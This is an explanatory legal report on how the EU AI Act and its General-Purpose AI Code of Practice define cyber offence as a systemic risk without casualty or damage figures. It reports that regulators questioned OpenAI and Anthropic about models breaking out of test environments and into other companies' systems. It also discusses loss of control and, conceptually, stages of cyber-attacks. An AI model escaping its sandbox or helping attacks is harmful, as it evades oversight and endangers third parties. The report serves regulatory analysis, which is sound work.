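# Cyber offence as a systemic risk in the EU's general-purpose AI Code of Practice, and its lack of casualty or damage figures

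## The EU rules for the most capable AI models, and whom they bind

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Much of it covers finished products and their uses, such as recruitment software or medical devices, but one chapter covers the large models on which other companies build those products. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary companion document from July 2025, lists cyber offence among the risks that they must always examine. Cyber offence here means the danger that a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks.

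Neither text gives a number of deaths or a sum of money at which such an attack becomes serious enough to count. The numbers in the Act determine which models the rules cover.

### Which models the rules cover

The rules start from the definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* reproduces. The definition covers models that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems or applications. A language model that writes code, translates and answers legal questions fits the definition, but a program that only reads X-rays does not. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the lower threshold for this class at 10^23 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model.

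A much smaller class within the broad one is general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and can have a significant impact on the EU market. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, with the text as amended to 27 July 2026, places a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. A model also belongs if the Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of outside experts.

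Because capabilities are hard to judge, the Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. A data centre that sustains 4 × 10^18 operations a second would take about 29 days to reach that threshold. A developer can therefore usually tell in advance that a model will cross it, and the notification rule relies on this. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will meet it. CSET counted GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above the threshold in July 2025.

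A provider may challenge the presumption by submitting arguments with its notification that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that these arguments must rest on what the model can do. The provider bears the burden of proof, and if the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

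The lack of a harm figure first makes a practical difference here. A company that wants to show that its model could never help with a serious cyber-attack has no casualty or damage threshold to stay below, so it has to persuade the Commission in general terms.

When the Commission designates a model by decision, it uses the criteria listed in Annex XIII. *Recital 111* gives examples, such as the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the types of input and output, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use. In its published answers on AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), the Commission notes that autonomy and tool use "can be decisive". These two criteria probably matter most for cyber offence, since breaking into a network takes many steps and requires software tools.

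Point (f) of the annex, in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, concerns whether a model has a high impact on the internal market because of its reach. The law presumes that it does once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. That presumption applies to only one of seven criteria, so having 10,000 business users does not by itself put a model in the class.

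The thresholds of 10^25 operations and 10,000 customers measure a model's training computation and its uptake, not the casualties or damage it could cause. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls under the rules even if it is useless to attackers. The presumption would not cover a model trained with a tenth of that computation, even if it were very good at breaking into the control systems of power grids. The Commission could still designate that model, but it would have to assess whether the model's capabilities or impact match those of the leading models, and would not have to estimate how many people a blackout might kill.

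The class is also defined relative to other models, unlike a threshold of harm. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from December 2024, describes the covered models as the most advanced "at that point in time", plus any with an equivalent impact. The Commission expects the set of covered models to change as the technology advances and society adapts to stronger models. Article 51 therefore allows it to amend the thresholds, though the consolidated text of July 2026 still sets the training compute threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations.

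Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out that the Act exempts some open-source models from documentation requirements, but not those with systemic risk. According to CSET, the rules will probably have effects outside Europe too, because training at this scale costs so much that a developer is unlikely to build a separate model for each jurisdiction.

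### The four duties in Article 55

Every provider of a general-purpose model has some paperwork to do. It must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55(1) adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk:

- They must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* shows that this includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.
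- They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks.
- They must track, document and report serious incidents.
- They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The word "cyber" appears only in the last of these duties, which is to protect the model itself from thieves and saboteurs. A thief might, for instance, copy the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Cyber offence, the subject of this report, means attacks on others by people using the model or by the model acting on its own. It falls under the general duties to evaluate the model and to mitigate systemic risk. Theft can also lead to cyber offence, because someone who steals the weights of a model that is good at hacking can run it without the developer's safeguards.

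The law requires a provider to "assess and mitigate" risks but gives little detail, and CSET fairly complains that it is unclear what that means in practice. It leaves open how much testing is enough and at what point a company has mitigated a risk. The Code exists to answer such questions.

### What signing the Code does, and what it leaves open

Independent experts drafted the Code in consultation with companies and other interested parties, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter, by far the longest, covers cyber offence and is for the few companies that Article 55 binds.

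The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as a voluntary tool that the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed as adequate for showing compliance. Signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. In its answers on signing, the Commission says it will focus enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code. They may withdraw at any time. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these providers, will review the Code at least every two years, and signatories will then decide whether to sign the new version.

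Article 55(2), in the copy at activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, grants a "presumption of conformity" to providers that comply with European harmonised standards, which are technical norms that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. It does not grant the presumption for signing the Code, although CSET writes that signatories enjoy it and UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, makes much the same claim. Under the Code's own statement of objectives, adherence is a guide to showing compliance but expressly not conclusive evidence of it. Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* paraphrases this to mean that following the Code alone does not guarantee compliance. A company could therefore, in principle, carry out every measure in the Safety and Security Chapter and still lose an argument with the Commission over whether it had done enough about cyber risk. That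 seems unlikely as long as the Commission supervises signatories by checking whether they follow the Code.

A provider that does not sign the Code still has all four duties but loses the ready-made way of showing that it has met them. It must demonstrate compliance through "other adequate means", report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's own measures with those in the Code. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. The gap analysis makes the Code the benchmark even for non-signatories, so its wording on cyber offence and its lack of casualty or damage figures affect them too.

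### Who has signed

The September 2026 version of the Commission's list has 21 companies that signed the whole Code. The best-known developers are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. On cyber offence it therefore stands where OpenAI and Google stand, while for transparency and copyright it has to prove compliance some other way. Meta refused outright and announced as much on 18 July 2025, eight days after publication. If it places a model with systemic risk on the EU market, it owes everything in Article 55 all the same.

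In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 full signatories to the Code of Practice. By September, eight of them were no longer listed, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, but none of the eight was a large developer. One new signatory, AI Studio Delta, had been added.

The list of signatories does not show which companies have systemic-risk models, because a company without one may also sign the Safety and Security Chapter. In 2024 the Commission thought that only a handful of companies developed such models. Absence from the list does not amount to a refusal, either. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the main Chinese developers, are not on it, but the AI Office included Chinese companies when it sent out questions in late August 2026, according to Arab48. A better summary is the European Commission's statement in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*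 that "most of the relevant providers" have signed.

### When the duties and the powers began

Providers have had to comply with their duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to compel and fine them only since 2 August 2026. In the year between, it held technical talks with the companies about their risk assessments.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into line with the rules. This later deadline covers all four models that CSET named as examples, but new models released after the start date had no such grace period. Whether a company is in breach therefore depends partly on when the model at issue was released.

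The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment is widely known as a postponement of the Act itself, but it did not change the dates for general-purpose models, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), written in November, confirms. Further provisions, which do not affect Article 55, began to apply on 2 December 2026. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) shows that they concern AI-made intimate imagery and the marking of synthetic content.

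Supervision has changed since October 2026. The AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models, according to the lawyer Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 6 November it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about cases in which their models had broken out of test environments and, in some instances, into other companies' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, disclosed this to reporters in Lisbon, and ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that her staff were still analysing the replies to the August requests. The first real test of these rules therefore concerns cyber-attacks, and the law gives no figure for how severe an attack must be.

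Some US states have chosen differently and define the risks that their AI laws address by numbers of casualties and amounts of damage.

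## How the AI Act defines systemic risk

The EU uses a verbal definition of systemic risk rather than a numerical harm threshold. The term comes from finance, where it means the danger that one failure, such as a run on a single bank, brings down the system around it. EU financial law has defined it without a figure since 2010, referring only to "serious negative consequences for the internal market and the real economy" (quoted in Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025, *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*).

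The AI Act has its own definition in Article 3(65), which *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reproduces in full. A risk has to pass three tests:

- It must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
- It must have "a significant impact on the Union market". The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
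- It must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain".

Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a provider can have duties relating to a kind of attack that nobody has yet carried out.

### Specific to high-impact capabilities

Under Article 3(64), a model's capabilities are high-impact if they are at least as strong as those on record for the leading general-purpose models. The meaning of "specific" is less clear, and Hacker and colleagues consider three readings of the word.

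On the strictest reading of the Act's definition, a systemic risk must belong to a category of harm, such as support for cyber-attacks, that is found only in the most advanced models. Cyber offence would then almost never qualify, because older models can support attacks too. On the loosest reading, the most advanced models need only have the relevant capability, even if every other model shares it. Plain text generation would then count as such a capability, and nearly any harm from it would qualify.

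Under the middle reading, a risk is specific if its probability and severity, taken together, are significantly higher with the most advanced models than with lesser ones. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open rule but conclude that this reading prevails. It fits Article 3(2), and it fits recital 110, under which systemic risks increase with model capabilities.

The natural way to show specificity is to compare a new model with an older one, for example on the same 100 simulated break-ins. If the new model succeeds in 40 and the old one in 5, the case for specificity is strong. If the scores are 40 and 37, the case is weak, even though the new model is just as alarming. Hacker and colleagues accept that a risk roughly equal across models does not count, however high it is in absolute terms. The Act does not specify how large the gap between models must be.

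The level of capability that counts as "high-impact" also rises as the leading models improve, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that it is not fixed. Hacker and colleagues call this a moving target problem, since a model that once led the field can drop out of the class while its risks and uses stay the same. When progress stalls, it becomes unclear which models are the most advanced. Under this definition, a model that can take over a hospital's network might pose a systemic risk this year but not in three years, once cheap models can do the same, even though patients would be no safer.

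*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, describes how a regulator could set a threshold for high-impact capabilities. The method combines a model's scores on up to six public tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and machine-learning engineering. It weights each test using principal component analysis, a statistical technique that condenses many correlated scores into a few underlying ones. The regulator can then check whether the model's weighted total reaches the level of a chosen reference model. The study uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example reference but leaves the actual choice to the regulator, and it recommends updating the tests and the threshold every six months.

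None of the six tests involves carrying out an attack. Vanschoren (2025) acknowledges this weakness in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, noting that a model with middling general scores may still help with cyber-attacks. He proposes a second trigger based on safety benchmarks, which test directly for harmful behaviour. This would catch a specialist hacking model that a general test misses, but it fits awkwardly with a definition that refers to the most advanced models.

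The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code want systemic risk interpreted narrowly. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say the core of the definition is that the risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. They wrote the chapter assuming it would bind only about 5 to 15 providers, and they urged the Commission to state that it will enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

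A provider might also argue that its safeguards remove the risk. Hacker and colleagues suggest that a leading model with near-perfect guardrails might not pose systemic risk. The Commission rejects this in its guidelines, saying that safeguards count towards the duty to mitigate systemic risk but do not change whether a model is classified as posing it. For cyber offence, the Commission has the better argument, because users find ways around safeguards and anyone who steals a model can remove them. But the guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the question.

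### A significant impact on the Union market

A risk can meet the market test through reach or through harm. Evidence of reach would include the number of users, business customers and products that contain the model. The Joint Research Centre's *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* cites model bias as an example of a risk that becomes relevant through wide use. Reach matters less for cyber offence, since one capable attacker with access to the model may be enough to cause serious harm.

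Cyber offence usually qualifies as a systemic risk because of the harm it could cause. As evidence, a provider or the Commission could cite records of past attacks, test results, or an analysis of which services would fail if an attack succeeded. Because the definition includes "reasonably foreseeable" harm, the attack need not have happened yet. The presumption based on training computation is consistent with this, since the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model above the threshold as one that could significantly affect the market through its reach or its harmful effects.

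The Act sets no numerical threshold for "significant" and does not specify what to measure. Lost revenue, the number of firms or member states affected, and the length of an outage are all plausible measures, but the same incident can rank high on one and low on another. Karathanasis, in *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, finds the wording ambiguous and repetitive, with "high-impact" and "significant impact" in the same sentence, and warns that people will apply it inconsistently.

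The term "Union market" is also unclear. Hacker and colleagues describe a narrow reading, limited to commercial interests, which reflects the Act's legal basis in the EU's power to harmonise the internal market. They prefer a broad reading, in which the market is a legal order that includes fundamental rights. An attack that disables ambulance dispatch in one city for a night might cost businesses almost nothing and still kill several people, so it could qualify under the broad reading alone. They concede that the wording does not settle the matter, because Article 3(65) still requires an impact on the market as well as the harm. Most large cyber-attacks would qualify under either reading because they stop companies from trading, so the ambiguity is a greater problem for discrimination or disinformation.

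Recital 110, part of the Act's preamble, helps clarify the definition with examples of systemic risk, including major accidents, "disruptions of critical sectors", serious consequences for public health and safety, and harm to public and economic security. An attack that halts a power grid or a payment network disrupts a critical sector whether or not anyone has estimated the financial cost.

The recital also lists offensive cyber capabilities among the risks that international approaches have identified, including the ways models can enable people to discover vulnerabilities, exploit them and use them in operations. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) quotes the recital's concern that "barriers to entry can be lowered". Both passages concern what a model adds to an attacker's abilities, whereas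 the passage on critical sectors concerns the damage. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) gave participants a list of the Act's risks that combined cyber offence and damage in its first category, disruption of critical sectors, "including via cyberattacks".

Recitals guide interpretation but create no duties. This recital makes it very hard to argue that cyber offence falls outside the definition, but it does not indicate how long a blackout must last to meet it.

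### Spread across the value chain

The value chain runs from the developer of a model, through the companies that build products on it, to the people who use those products. Hacker and colleagues describe the spread of risk along this chain as vertical. They contrast it with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which addresses horizontal spread from user to user.

An offensive capability can spread from a model to the products built on it. If a developer sells access to a model and 500 companies build coding assistants on it, each assistant may inherit the ability to find and exploit software flaws. Useful evidence of how far the capability could spread would include the number of such products, whether anyone can download the model, and whether its safeguards still work inside other companies' products.

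The damage from a cyber-attack usually spreads from one victim's computers to the next, rather than along the value chain. Article 3(65) leaves it unclear whether this kind of spread counts. Suppose one person with private access to a model uses it to create a worm, a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine. The worm could cross Europe in a day without passing through any product built on the model. If the definition covers only spread from a model to the products built on it, the worm would fail the test. The Code refers to the spread of the "impact", which supports counting the damage itself, but it keeps the words "across the value chain".

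### What the Code adds to the definition

Appendix 1.1 of the Code turns the interests named in Article 3(65) into five types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Among its examples are risks to critical sectors or infrastructure and to economic security. Appendix 1.2 then sets out the nature of systemic risks. It has three "essential" characteristics, which repeat the Act's three tests without making them more precise, and six "contributing" ones, which are mostly new:

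- **Capability-dependent.** The risk grows with the model's capabilities or first appears at the frontier.
- **Reach-dependent.** The risk grows as the model's reach grows.
- **High velocity.** Harm can arrive faster than anyone can respond, for instance when attackers exploit a flaw within hours and companies need weeks to install the fix.
- **Compounding or cascading.** One harm sets off others, as when a power cut stops water pumps and mobile phone masts.
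- **Difficult or impossible to reverse.** Once criminals have published a million medical records, nobody can make them private again.
- **Asymmetric impact.** A few people or events can cause harm out of all proportion to their number.

These characteristics largely take the place of the casualty or damage thresholds used elsewhere. Under the Code, a company considers how the harm would come about, how fast it would spread and whether anyone could undo it, rather than estimating the total harm and comparing it with a threshold. This suits cyber-attacks in one respect, because a security team can often tell in advance whether an attack would cascade, even though its cost is hard to predict.

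None of the six characteristics measures the size of the harm. If a teenager permanently deletes a village sports club's only membership list, the harm is fast and irreversible but trivial. Only the words "significant impact" exclude such a case, so the characteristics only partly replace a casualty or damage figure. The Code also does not weight the characteristics or specify how many must be present.

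The characteristics' formal role is to help signatories identify systemic risks. Under Measure 2.1 of the Code, a signatory lists the risks that might be systemic, analyses their nature and sources, and decides which ones are. Signatories do not make this decision for cyber offence, because Appendix 1.4 names it as a systemic risk that every signatory must identify. The drafters considered the characteristics when they drew up that list, so the characteristics help explain the purpose of the cyber offence entry.

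In recital (i) of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the official text of the chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues write that signatories in doubt about Appendix 1 are to interpret it in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm under Article 3(2) and the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). For example, a signatory unsure whether a regional chain of dialysis clinics belongs to a "critical sector" would ask how likely its model is to enable an attack on the clinics and how badly patients would suffer. It would then ask whether the harm could be significant for the market and spread at scale. A signatory acting in good faith would not choose a reading merely because it means less work.

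The rule specifies what signatories must consider, but not how to combine probability and severity. A 1% chance of 1,000 deaths and a certainty of 10 deaths both give an expected toll of 10. A company that multiplies probability by severity will treat them alike, while one that gives extra weight to catastrophes will treat the first as the greater risk. Article 3(2) defines risk as a "combination" of probability and severity, which allows either method. The reference to Article 3(65) is also partly circular, because a signatory unsure how serious a harm must be is sent back to the word "significant".

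Recital (g) invokes the precautionary principle for risks on which scientific data are missing or poor, and signatories agree to consider where current trends in adoption and development are heading. A company therefore cannot treat the lack of a past disaster as proof that one is unlikely.

### Two invented attacks

In the first case, criminals use a leading model to break into a car-parts manufacturer. They destroy its production software and its backups, and the company loses €2 billion. Rivals take over its orders, no other firm's systems fail and nobody is hurt.

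In the second, criminals use the same model to find a flaw in a free file-compression component used in thousands of software products. They infect 3 million computers across the EU within two days. Cleaning each one costs €40, for a total of €120 million, about a seventeenth of the manufacturer's loss.

A threshold of €1 billion would cover the attack on the manufacturer but not the one through the component. The EU definition fits the component attack better, because that attack is fast and asymmetric and affects businesses in every member state. It could also cascade if some of the computers belong to hospitals or power companies. The manufacturer's loss is enormous for its owners, but the market absorbs it and the damage does not spread.

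Both answers could be wrong. For the manufacturer, the answer depends on why the damage stopped there. If the attack worked only because the factory ran unusual software of its own, the risk is probably not systemic. If the model could do the same to any of 300 similar factories and the criminals happened to choose one, the risk extends to all 300, and the definition applies to the risk rather than to the damage done. The attack on the component might not meet the definition, because it spreads through the software supply chain, which may not be the "value chain" in Article 3(65), and because €40 per computer may not add up to a significant impact. If last year's models could have found the flaw just as easily, the risk is not specific to the most advanced models and fails the definition however far the infection spreads.

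### Arguments for and against an open definition

Defenders of open wording usually argue that it keeps pace with technology. Samwald and colleagues make this argument in recital (i), calling for a purposive reading, one guided by the aim of the rules, so that the chapter stays "effective, relevant, and future-proof". Carey (2025) criticises the definition in *Regulating Uncertainty*, but one of his examples shows the danger of precise rules. To protect fish stocks, the EU regulated the mesh size of nets so that small fish could escape. Scientists later questioned the policy because removing the large fish had weakened the genetic stock. A damage figure for cyber-attacks written in 2024 would have been based on similarly early science.

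The definition's open wording also covers harms that are hard to value in money. Hacker and colleagues make this point about discrimination and misinformation, and it also applies to some cyber-attacks. The theft of a country's health records, for example, may cost little to clean up but still do lasting harm to the patients.

Carey's main objection is that the definition lacks legal certainty. A provider should be able to tell in advance what the law requires, and he argues that this is impossible when the definition is tied to the best existing models, because it always depends on models that have already appeared. He also objects that the open wording lets the companies that create systemic risk decide much of what the term means. Because they have the expertise, they can steer the assessment towards whatever they can measure and model technically.

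The definition could also be applied unevenly. Hacker and colleagues cite Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario, who argue that computer scientists, lawyers and risk engineers can each model systemic risk legitimately and reach incompatible results, and that no regulator has a principled way to reconcile them. Two signatories could honestly assess the attack on the compression component and disagree about whether it was significant. Hacker and colleagues would separate the definition of systemic risk from the choice of which models the duties apply to, and would base that choice on explicit thresholds, such as computation or benchmark scores. They do not conclude that the Act needs a casualty figure.

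Carey wrote while the Code was still in draft. The final version requires signatories to treat cyber offence as a systemic risk, which weakens his objection on scope. His objection remains strong on severity, because the Code leaves open how serious an attack must be, and companies have the discretion he describes in deciding that.

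## What the Code means by cyber offence

Samwald and colleagues describe cyber offence in two sentences in Appendix 1.4(3) of the Code. The first covers risks from "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems", such as critical infrastructure. Under the second, the risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and "significantly increasing the potential impact achieved in offensive cyber operations". A model could have these effects through, for example, automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use and attack scaling.

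The chapter's glossary does not define "large-scale", "sophisticated" or "cyber-attack", but it defines "including". The items listed after that word are the minimum that the term requires, and the list is open-ended. The definition also applies to "includes" in the second sentence, because the glossary extends each definition to grammatical variations. Signatories must therefore always consider attacks on critical systems, but attacks on other targets can count too.

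### What the entry obliges a company to do

Cyber offence is one of the Code's specified systemic risks, so for every model the chapter covers, the signatory writes cyber offence scenarios, tests the model, estimates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable. By contrast, legal definitions of serious harm often limit duties to those whose conduct could cause that kind of harm.

A company whose new model fails all but the easiest hacking exercises must still go through those steps and report the results to the AI Office. It may do so more briefly, since recital (c) ties the depth of the work to the level of risk, but it cannot skip the work by arguing that no attack with its model would be "large-scale".

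The wording still matters because it determines what the company studies, and two teams could reach opposite conclusions about the same model if they picture different harms. A team that pictures an attack on a power grid will test whether the model understands industrial control systems, while one that pictures mass fraud will test how well it writes deceptive emails.

Measure 9.3 of the Code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents involving a signatory's model. The signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. A single death is enough, and a breach need not be large or sophisticated. These rules are more concrete about harm than the entry on cyber offence, but they apply only after an incident has occurred.

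### "Enabling"

Under the second sentence of the entry, a model enables an attack if it lowers the barriers to one, whatever the provider intended. This includes attacks that the attacker could have managed without the model.

The Code is less clear on whether "enabling" covers a model that attacks on its own initiative. The phrase "malicious actors" suggests people who use the model as a tool. Autonomous attacks also fit another specified risk, loss of control, which covers humans losing the ability to direct a model or shut it down. But the first sentence of the definition does not specify who carries out the attack, and "operational use" could describe a model working alone. In November 2026, the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about cases in which models broke out of test environments. These cases probably belong under both headings. A company that filed them only under loss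 of control might never assess how much damage criminals could do with the same capabilities.

The word "attacks" excludes accidents. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, thought accidents deserved more attention. Its *EU AI Act* (2024), a summary of its comments on the first draft, warned that failures in AI-written code could cause outages like the one set off by the security company CrowdStrike. The final Code places such an outage under the risk of major accidents in Appendix 1.1, not under cyber offence, even if it shuts down hospitals. The signatory decides for itself whether that risk is systemic.

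### "Large-scale sophisticated"

The Code puts "large-scale" and "sophisticated" side by side, so the natural reading is that an attack must be both. The drafters could have written "or", as they did between the two effects in the next sentence. This reading would exclude a crude scam email sent to 5 million people, which isn't sophisticated, and an expert break-in at one small law firm, which isn't large-scale. It would include a worm that spreads through a previously unknown flaw into thousands of companies.

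Scale could refer to the number of targets, the number of people affected, the area or the damage. A criminal attack that shut down a single grid operator and cut off 2 million homes would be small if measured only by the number of targets. But the entry expressly requires signatories to consider attacks on critical systems, many of which have a single operator, so scale must include an attack's consequences. The Code does not specify how large those consequences must be.

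An attack's sophistication is best measured by the skill and effort it would take without the model. With a good model, a student might do in an afternoon what used to take a team of experts. If sophistication were measured by the effort still required, attacks would count as less sophisticated as models improved, and the most dangerous model would be rated as posing the least risk of this kind.

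The glossary contains a possible yardstick for a sophisticated attack. It defines "non-state external threats" as attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, and who already have major attack infrastructure but no access to the target. This profile puts a figure on the attacker's budget, though the Code gives none for the damage. The Code uses the profile to set the level of protection a company needs against people who might steal its models. No rule extends it to cyber offence, but a signatory could reasonably treat an attack as sophisticated if it would take a team like that to carry it out without the model's help.

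The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gave an example set at a much higher level, in which a model fully automates attacks at the scale of a well-resourced state cyber organisation, at a cost competitive with human experts or lower. The draft included the example only to show how a company could write an unacceptable risk tier, and expressly did not endorse its content. The example would be a poor guide to where cyber offence begins, because a model could be very useful to a criminal gang long before it could do the work of a state cyber organisation.

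### Many simple attacks

Suppose a model helps 20,000 unconnected petty criminals each hack into one small firm and steal €5,000. The total loss is €100 million, but no single attack is large or sophisticated.

This crime wave is not cyber offence under the first sentence alone. The second sentence supports the opposite reading. It refers to lower barriers in "offensive cyber operations" generally, without requiring that the operations be large or sophisticated, and under the glossary whatever follows "includes" is part of the minimum. On that reading, a model that enables thousands of people to hack small firms is covered. The counter-argument is that the second sentence only explains the first and cannot extend it, because otherwise the word "sophisticated" would be almost redundant.

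Under Recital (i), doubtful cases depend on the probability and severity of harm and on the definition of systemic risk. This favours counting the attacks together when they add up to serious harm across the EU, because the assessment covers risk stemming from the model, whoever uses it. The example of "attack scaling" also supports this. The wider reading seems somewhat better, but a company could reasonably argue for the narrower one.

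The case is easier if one gang uses the model to run all 20,000 break-ins. Investigators would treat them as a single campaign, and running so many intrusions at once takes a lot of organisation even if each one is simple.

If unconnected attacks fall outside the entry, a signatory would still have to consider them under Measure 2.1 as a possible risk to public or economic security. But it would decide for itself whether the risk was systemic, and it could use acceptance criteria other than risk tiers if tiers were unsuitable. For cyber offence, the Code requires signatories to treat the risk as systemic and to use risk tiers.

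### Lower barriers and greater impact

The two effects in the second sentence concern different attackers. Lower barriers let people attack who previously lacked the skill, money, time or tools, while greater impact comes from people who could already attack. If six experienced criminals used to break into four companies a month and a model lets them break into 40, the potential damage is far greater even though there are no new attackers. Either effect alone meets the definition, so a company that tests only whether its model helps beginners has not tested whether it makes experienced attackers more damaging.

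Both effects are forms of uplift, so they need a point of comparison, and the entry does not specify one. An attacker without the new model might have only a search engine, or might have last year's models. If each of five successive models cuts the time needed for an attack by 20% compared with the one before, a company could call every step modest, even though the fifth model has cut the original time by about two thirds. A careful assessment therefore needs a comparison with the previous model, to show what the new release adds, and a comparison with a fixed baseline, to show how far the barriers have fallen in total.

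"Significantly" has no measure either, and companies have supplied their own in their Frameworks.

The four examples follow the course of an attack. A vulnerability is a flaw in software, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. "Operational use" is the vaguest of the four and presumably means carrying out the attack on a live network, for instance by moving from one machine to the next undetected. "Attack scaling" means repeating an attack against many targets. The Code introduces the examples with "e.g.", so a signatory cannot assume that they are the only methods it has to consider. Phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into handing over a password, is a common way into a network but is not on the list.

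Defenders need some of the same skills as attackers. A bank, for example, might use a model's automated vulnerability discovery to find flaws in its own systems. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, notes that such capabilities also have beneficial uses and do not necessarily mean that a model poses systemic risk. The cyber offence entry in the final Code is consistent with this, because it ties the risk to malicious actors and attacks.

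### Definitions and figures elsewhere in EU law

One term in the entry, "critical infrastructure", has a binding definition from outside the Code. The glossary gives priority to the definitions in Article 3 of the AI Act, and Article 3(62) uses the definition in Directive (EU) 2022/2557 on the resilience of critical entities. The Directive defines critical infrastructure as an asset, facility, equipment, network or system, or part of one, that is necessary to provide an essential service. A service is essential if it is crucial for vital societal functions, economic activities, public health and safety, or the environment.

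The directive's definition sets no minimum size for infrastructure. The computers of a regional chain of dialysis clinics could qualify if patients depend on them for treatment, even though an attack would affect only one region. The term "critical systems" is broader, because infrastructure is only one example of it. It could include a login service that thousands of companies use, even if the service doesn't meet the directive's definition.

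The closest parallel for the scale of an attack is in the NIS2 Directive of 2022, the EU's general law on cybersecurity for important organisations. NIS2 defines a "large-scale cybersecurity incident" without specifying a sum of money. In 2024 the Commission adopted two more detailed regulations that do contain figures, one under NIS2 and the other under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks, insurers and other financial firms.

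| Law | Term | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive, Article 6(7) | Large-scale cybersecurity incident | Disruption beyond one member state's capacity to respond, or a significant impact on at least two member states |
| Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690, under NIS2 | Significant incident | Any one of several criteria, including a direct financial loss above €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower, or a death |
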